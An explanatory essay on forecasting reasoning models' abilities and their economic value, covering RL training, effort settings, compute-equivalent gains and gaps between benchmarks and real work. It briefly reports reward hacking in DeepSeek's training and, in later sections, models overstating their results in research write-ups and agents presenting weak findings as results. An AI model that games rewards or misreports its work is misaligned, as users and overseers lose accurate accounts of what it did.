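# Forecasting what reasoning AI models can do, how much work they will automate, and what that is worth

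## What reasoning models are and what an automation forecast must predict

A reasoning model is a language model that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against assuming that these models reason as people do, because the term refers only to writing out those steps. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and scores on mathematics, programming and science tests then rose so fast that companies, investors and economists began using them to predict how much paid work AI will do and what that work will be worth. Estimating that value from test scores takes several steps, and it is difficult partly because the training method suits some kinds of work much better than others.

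### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During pretraining, software feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real text more likely. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measures the model's error as surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token given one sixteenth has a surprisal of four bits. Training lowers the average surprisal over the whole text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*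 (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers used to turn it into one mainly by using answers written by people and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in many reasoning tasks the reward can now come from a program that checks the outcome, so it needs no human opinion.

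Guo and colleagues published an unusually full account of the procedure, which they applied to a version of the model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program then marks the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, and none for the quality of the reasoning itself. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

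advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, but only 4 are correct. Those 4 score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make text like the correct attempts more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable, and it limits how far one adjustment can go. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, so useful questions are ones the model answers correctly on some attempts but not all.

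DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work, go back and try other approaches, though nobody had given it worked examples of this to copy during reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which gave the model plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues more generally that later techniques mostly harness what pretraining has already produced.

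The important limit for a forecaster is that this kind of training depends on tasks whose answers can be checked. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME but won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model's answers suit users' general requests. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added training stages that used human-labelled data and rewards from learned models of preference. This raised the AlpacaEval result to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only to 79.8%. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 steps, because longer training encouraged reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the job well. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. Plenty of paid work is more like writing than like the AIME. More than a year later, *SARL* (2026), which proposes a way to train without known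 answers, still described the dependence on checkable tasks as a bottleneck.

### Running the model

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A model commonly uses more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts, from which some procedure picks one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A related model, trained further on programming, scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. But a customer who wants one good report cannot submit 10,000 of them, so a forecast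 based on the higher score would not apply to most office work.

Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much test-time compute a model may use on a request. OpenAI's current developer guide lists values from "none" to "max", depending on the model, with lower settings favouring speed and fewer tokens. When Epoch AI, a research group, ran benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. Buyers usually pay by the token, so a score reported without its effort setting gives readers little idea of what it cost to achieve.

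An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and the scaffold is the software that gives it those tools and runs the loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the budget runs out. The original R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Some products now divide the work among subagents, and Raschka describes a setting of GPT-5.6 Sol that uses four of them to finish sooner. Two companies can get quite different results from the same model because one has built a better scaffold or connected it to the right files.

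Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Two standard mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, were already saturated when o1 appeared, so OpenAI switched to the AIME. Extrapolating from a saturated benchmark is misleading because scores level off near 100% whether or not the models are still improving.

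OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published recipe that others could copy. During 2025, reasoning effort became adjustable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted a budget of thinking tokens, and Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* shows that GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default but can do more on request. Reasoning models set the records on Epoch AI's capabilities index between March 2025 and March 2026. As of December 2026, every leading model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists efforts from "low" to "max", with no way to turn reasoning off, while the company's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra offers the full range from "none" upwards. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes effort as a setting for the user to calibrate. "Reasoning model" now describes a way of running nearly any model rather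 than a separate class of models.

Reasoning does not account for everything that has improved since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict text as suggesting that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Progress in pretraining then picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, so a forecaster who credits all of 2026's progress to reasoning will get its contribution wrong.

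### Five quantities that forecasts confuse

Automation forecasts tend to conflate five different things, which are a test score, success on a real task, work that a client accepts, time or cost saved, and profit or output. For example, a consulting firm might sell market reports that each take an analyst ten hours to draft. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model's **test score** is 95% on a benchmark of questions about company accounts and market data. A report might depend on twenty such answers, and if errors were independent, the model would get all twenty right in only 36% of reports (0.95^20). Errors tend to cluster in practice, so the true share could well be higher. But the benchmark leaves out much of what a report needs, such as finding the right version of a spreadsheet or noticing that the client changed its definition of revenue last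 year, so **success on the real task** has to be measured separately. Longer tasks offer more places to go wrong, so some forecasters track a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability.

OpenAI's results from the launch of o1-preview are direct evidence that the first step can fail for written work. Human trainers who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred o1-preview to the older GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. A client report combines both kinds of work. Software can check the growth rates in it but can't as easily check whether the recommendation is sensible.

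**Client acceptance** is another measure, and it only partly overlaps with success. A client can reject an accurate report because it answers the wrong question, or accept a faulty one because he misses the mistakes. Suppose that 25 of every 100 drafts go out without rewriting and satisfy the client.

The analyst has to check all 100 drafts because nobody knows in advance which 25 are good, so the firm's saving isn't simply 25% of its drafting time. The checking cost is the human time and money spent deciding whether an AI's output is good enough to use, and here it is three hours a draft. A good draft then saves seven of the original ten hours. A bad draft that needs five more hours of repair saves two. The average **time saved** is 3.25 hours per report, or about a third. If repair takes eight hours instead of five, each bad draft takes an hour longer than writing the report from scratch,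 and the average saving drops to one hour. Doubling the acceptance rate to 50%, with repair still at five hours, would raise the saving only to 4.5 hours. In this example, adding three hours to the repair time changes the saving more than doubling the acceptance rate does, and benchmark scores don't measure repair time.

The firm's **profit** may not rise by the value of the time saved. At a labour cost of $60 an hour, the 3.25 hours saved per report are worth $195, less perhaps $25 for the model and its software. The firm gains the remaining $170 only if it pays for fewer hours or sells more reports. If its analysts are salaried and its client list is fixed, the analysts have spare time or write better reports for the same price. Clients who learn how the drafts are made may ask for a discount, which would pass the gain to them. If the firm bills by the hour, at $150 say, its revenue falls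 by nearly $490 per report unless it bills for other work. An economist interested in **output** would ask what the analysts produce in the hours they no longer spend drafting.

### Tasks, jobs and assistance

The analyst in this example has an assistant. She finishes sooner but is still responsible for every report. Automating the task would mean the firm sends out reports that no analyst has drafted or corrected, perhaps with a spot check. Automating her job would mean also automating everything else she does in a week: interviewing clients, presenting findings, training juniors, and taking the call when a figure turns out to be wrong.

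Headcount can fall even if nobody's job is automated. If drafting fills 40% of an analyst's week and AI cuts that time by a third, she gains about 13% of her week. Across a team of eight such analysts, that is roughly one full-time post. The firm could do the same work with seven people, or keep all eight and take on more clients. Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle speed up or perform, is not enough to predict which will happen.

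Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that the gap between tasks and jobs would stay wide for some time. Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check and the pretraining text already contains the relevant knowledge, and Epoch AI argued that most valuable work fails at least one of these conditions. In video editing, for example, instructions for the software are all over the internet, but very little is written about how to tell whether a cut works, and an experienced person has to spend time judging each attempt. Epoch AI did think that models might improve a good deal at legal writing and financial modelling, because readers can recognise quality there even without a formal test. The same is plausibly true of client reports. But the argument is about how easily developers can train models for a task, and developers have strong reasons to find easier ways of checking valuable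 work. The argument therefore better supports a prediction about which tasks models will learn first than a claim that some tasks will always be beyond them.

### What a usable forecast states

A forecast is useful to other people when it gives a quantity, a date, a probability range and a way to check the result. The same Epoch AI essay contains a good example and a poor one. It gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than top human mathematicians. To pass the essay's test, the AI must find a correct proof or disproof of a given mathematical statement within 30 days, more reliably than any individual mathematician could in the same time. Nobody has said who would choose the statements, but something close to this contest could be run and would give an answer. The essay also predicted that reliable agents for operating a computer would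 arrive "significantly later" than high-quality reasoning models. That may prove true, but the prediction has no date or probability, so it could be defended after almost any outcome.

A forecast of a yes-or-no event needs a single probability, such as 3 in 5. One outcome is little evidence of whether that probability was good, so judging it takes a run of such forecasts. Forecasts of shares, hours and dollars need a range. A usable forecast for the consulting firm might be: "There is an 80% probability that, in the last quarter of 2027, between 40% and 70% of our AI-drafted market reports will satisfy the client without rewriting, at a model cost of no more than $20 each, counted over 200 consecutive reports." The cost limit rules out making a thousand attempts per report to meet the forecast, and counting consecutive reports rules out selecting easy ones. Hours saved and profit would each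 need a separate forecast with a wider range, because each combines the uncertainty in this forecast with uncertainty about repair times, prices and the firm's own decisions.

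## Separating the gain due to reasoning from other progress

A forecaster needs to separate the gain due to reasoning from progress in pretraining, data and tools, because one may end sooner than the other. If reasoning gave a one-time gain that companies have already captured, extending the 2025 trend overstates future progress. The trend is a better guide if the gain keeps growing as companies spend more on reasoning.

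### Converting a score into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) studies techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as giving a model a web browser or asking it to think step by step. Because ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a test of general knowledge are not the same amount of progress, the paper proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the technique.

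In 2025 Epoch AI applied this to reasoning in four steps:

1. Collect the scores and training compute of several non-reasoning models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit an S-curve of score against the logarithm of training compute.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and read off how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match it.
4. Divide that by the compute the developer actually used for the non-reasoning counterpart.

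Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its pairs probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their counterparts. If so, counting that extra compute in step 4 would lower a gain of 9 to no less than 7.5.

The curve is S-shaped because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. It becomes a straight line if the analyst replaces each score s with its log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). Then:

gain = 10^((new log-odds − old log-odds) ÷ slope)

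The slope is the rise in the log-odds of a model's score for each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose it is 1.1, and a reasoning model scores 75% where its non-reasoning counterpart scores 50%. The log-odds of 50% are 0 and those of 75% are ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing the difference by the slope gives 1, so the reasoning model's advantage is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

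The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope, which analysts often have to fit to a handful of models. The same two scores give a gain of 24 with a slope of 0.8, and 5.4 with a slope of 1.5. Small errors in the new score also matter more when scores are high. At a slope of 1.1, a rise from 90% to 95% gives a gain of 4.8, but if the true new score is 94% or 96%, the gain is 3.2 or 7.8. Around 75%, a one-point error only moves the gain between about 9 and 11. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) found that models had already reached 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used.

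The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of compute, with any single multiplier as one point on that function. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues had noticed that prompts asking for step-by-step thinking typically help bigger models more. A multiplier from 2024's models is therefore a poor constant for a 2027 forecast.

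### Epoch AI's estimates for the first reasoning models

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI estimated that o1 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. It made similar estimates using two sets of competition mathematics problems, other early OpenAI reasoning models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100 and centred near 10. A gain of 10 is large but not unprecedented. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step prompting alone gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, while making models about ten times as expensive to run.

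Users could switch extended thinking off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Epoch AI could also divide the gain between training and longer thinking. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, credited that gain to training, and credited the rest to longer thinking. The split was roughly even. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may have come from longer thinking.

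The gain also depended on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with a large thinking budget was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on all the benchmarks it tracked, and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them and an improvement of more than five points on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suspects that tasks with easily checked answers gain more, but says the gain on a particular benchmark is hard to predict. On AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for its writing.

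Epoch AI called several things about its own method "quite suspicious", including the choice of which pairs of models to compare. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning. If so, the estimated gain from reasoning includes improvements that came from elsewhere.

Another problem pushes the estimate down. Newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so a curve fitted through them overstates the effect of compute. If the fitted slope in the example above is 1.1 but compute alone would give 0.8, the true gain is 24 rather than 10.

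Some baseline models had also benefited from reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1, learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, which is one reason Epoch AI left that pair out.

The choice of benchmarks also favours reasoning models, because most of the benchmarks have closed, checkable answers. Davidson and colleagues had already shown that the gain from one improvement can vary greatly between tasks. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. So "about ten times" is a fair order of magnitude for what early reasoning models gained on mathematics and science tests, but it shouldn't be used in a forecast about client reports.

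### Comparing trends instead of pairs

A forecaster can avoid matching models by fitting one line over time to reasoning models and another to the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability. It judged each curve by fitting it to early data and checking its predictions for the following months. On three of the measures, which lean towards mathematics and programming, separate lines predicted best. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools.

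In September 2026 Epoch AI put the trend on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The difference of 8 points a year may not all be due to reasoning, because the last non-reasoning model in that series is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and nobody knows how fast such models would have improved if companies had kept putting their main effort into them. The gap between paired reasoning and non-reasoning models in the same data also varies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3 and o1 scored 13.3 above the latest GPT-4o, while the January 2025 "thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about one point above the ordinary version.

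The jump was a one-time gain, so a forecast shouldn't project it forward. Whether the steeper slope continues depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

One view is that reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives a model new abilities. The other is that it only makes the model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. If the second view is right, the abilities of the base model (the model after pretraining alone) limit how much this training can help, and the gain runs out as the trained model approaches that limit.

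Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model solves the problem within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance over 256 attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

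Training can help and hurt a model at the same time. In an invented example, a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. Its average on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the group's own training runs, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share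 of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Results differed little among the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised success rates at both low and high numbers of attempts.

A model making hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. This probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure it finds gains from reinforcement learning at every k. But Yue and colleagues had already read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such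 problems it solved. On the AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. The same crossover also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

The training method gives a reason to expect a ceiling on the problems a model can learn to solve. A model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. It argues that developers can raise the ceiling by adding some structure to the training, so that the model starts to solve some hard problems. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training recipes mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve, but this doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

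The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that hadn't finished pretraining, and their GSM8K scores improved both with one attempt per problem and with 32. When the models were first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made them more consistent. The first result is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and found that the range of problems they could solve shrank. However, those base models had finished pretraining, and 32 attempts may be too few to show base models overtaking the trained ones, a crossover that appears at 128.

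For facts, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning helps a model recall what it already knows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on three sets of trivia-style questions. Reinforcement learning gave a clear advantage up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose towards 256. This would be expected if the model already contained the facts before the training but rarely produced them.

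In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes testing whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each component skill separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes the solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, withheld the combination f(g(x)), and found that reinforcement learning could teach it. If the model lacks the skills themselves, it needs other training first.

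Qu's own experiments on three small models add the condition that a model must sometimes reach a complete solution during training. Models that had mastered every component still failed to improve without one. After a modest amount of teaching on combinations of components, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The tasks were synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models, but the account fits the conflicting results better than either simple view does.

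If Qu is right, it makes little sense to forecast the gain from reasoning separately from progress in pretraining. A better base model gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on, so the faster pretraining progress of 2026 should increase the gain from reasoning training too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found direct evidence of this link: models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. A developer can therefore use the base model's pass@k to help predict the result of a training run, but outsiders rarely have access to the base model.

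The dispute matters less to someone buying the work than it might seem. A consulting firm that wants one good report gains a great deal if a model's chance of writing one rises from 2% to 60%, even if the model had the ability all along.

### Measuring the gain on current models

Leading models now rarely have a non-reasoning counterpart, and OpenAI does not disclose the size of its latest ones, so Epoch AI's method is hard to repeat. A tester can instead run one model at several effort settings, with the same questions, tools and prompts, and record the score, tokens, cost and time at each.

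In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on tasks from paid professional work, where experts compare a model's output with a professional's. Both models did better as effort rose. GPT-5's results also improved by 5 percentage points with a better prompt, which told it, among other things, to look over its documents before submitting them. Anyone who changes the prompt and the effort setting together will credit reasoning with some of the gain from the prompt.

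For 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five settings on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of knowledge work, coding and science:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
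| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium adds nine points and uses 77% more tokens. Going from medium to max adds only five more points and uses three times as many tokens. Between high and extra high, token use rises by about a quarter and the rounded score doesn't change.

In a note on metrics, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two main ways to reduce such a curve to a single number. An analyst can report the score at a high level of spending, where the curve has flattened, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The first number is not clearly defined if the curve never flattens, and the second does not exist if the model never reaches the fixed score.

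Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports a score of 45 for the model with reasoning off, although the lowest setting OpenAI lists is "low". On the same, earlier version of the index, the model scored 50 at medium effort and 53 at max, so reasoning while answering added eight points, five of them by medium effort. The model's 57 on the newer version isn't comparable with these scores because the tests changed.

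On the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 at medium effort, three points higher than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored at max effort. Higher effort therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

Setting names are a poor basis for comparing companies, since one company's "max" may use far more computation than another's. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 but used 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra, and cost $7.63, compared with $3.26. Plotting scores against tokens shows how much each model writes to get its result, but plotting them against cost is more useful to a buyer because it also accounts for the price per token.

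This comparison misses part of the gain, because a model with reasoning switched off has still been trained with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about half the gain was already present in such a model. GPT-6 Astra gains eight points by thinking longer, but the full contribution of reasoning is probably larger.

The measured gain from reasoning effort can depend heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In a basic scaffold, where the model kept only the notes it chose to write, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max. In a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, leaving almost no room for effort to make a difference. The full run in the basic scaffold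 cost more at low effort (about $38,000) than at max (about $26,000).

More thinking can also be wasted. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports that on more than 150 web research tasks, three of the four best models did no better or did worse at higher effort, while costing significantly more. FutureSearch argues that web research depends mostly on finding and judging sources, and that the models spent the extra tokens doubting good findings or chasing marginal ones. It found that extra effort did help Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, which used it to find better sources and cross-check them. Because the effect of effort changed within the same kind of work, how much effort helps one generation of models is weak evidence of how much it will help the next.

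## Checking whether a benchmark gain carries over to ordinary work

Even a correctly measured benchmark gain may not appear in ordinary work. A benchmark score can overstate a model's usefulness because developers train models mainly on tasks that software can check, automatic graders pass work that people would reject, averages hide inconsistency, and models guess when they don't know the answer. Scores can also be too low, often because the tester gave the model poor software or too small a budget. Forecasters have no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel, so they have to estimate both for the particular score and job.

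### Work that software can't check

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Reasoning models are also trained most on such tasks, so these benchmarks probably overstate how well a model does the rest of an analyst's job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform inside the company. The models did worse on tasks that employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original test suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) breaks down OpenAI's figures by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex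 coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Difficulty of checking can't fully explain the weaker results, because engineers can test inference code fairly directly.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmarks imply agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they manage inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they manage inside Google, with 80% success required in every case. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's capabilities index and some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible for anyone. The kind of task also matters. In a post on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that models handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer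 by looking at the screen.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers work that depends on judgement. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. The models improved over the year, but a rating in words is hard to extrapolate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish.

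Whole research projects are harder still, because the agent has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and more credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

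The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, never received an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But both submissions also broke the conference's technical requirements, a failing that doesn't depend on the graders' taste.

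*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports a test that did not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence of how well they can invent one.

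By contrast, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that on eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend a model three months older than Opus 5.5 would have been only about 1.15 times as efficient as the best experts. The jobs also differed. Opus 5.5 had to choose good experiments for a given task, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had to manage a week's work and recognise that their results weren't good enough. For the consulting firm,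 this suggests that a model may become good at choosing the next analysis long before the firm can rely on it to decide that a report is ready for the client.

### Grading by software and by people

Programming is a good place to compare automatic tests with human review because both can judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and tests determine whether the change works. In a live project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) would decide whether to merge the change into the main version.

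METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The main comparison used changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the AI results by 0.68, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the score based on maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points below the test score.

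The adjusted figure is the right one for comparing a model with people. A firm that wants to know how many changes its own reviewers will accept should use the unadjusted figure, which is lower. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half as many changes as passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the work after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and it improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so the discount for a current model should be smaller. On the other hand, the original human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average,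 and larger changes give a reviewer more to object to. In an earlier, smaller check, METR (2025) looked for faults such as inadequate testing and missing documentation on tasks where the average change was more than 500 lines.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence for a widening gap, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

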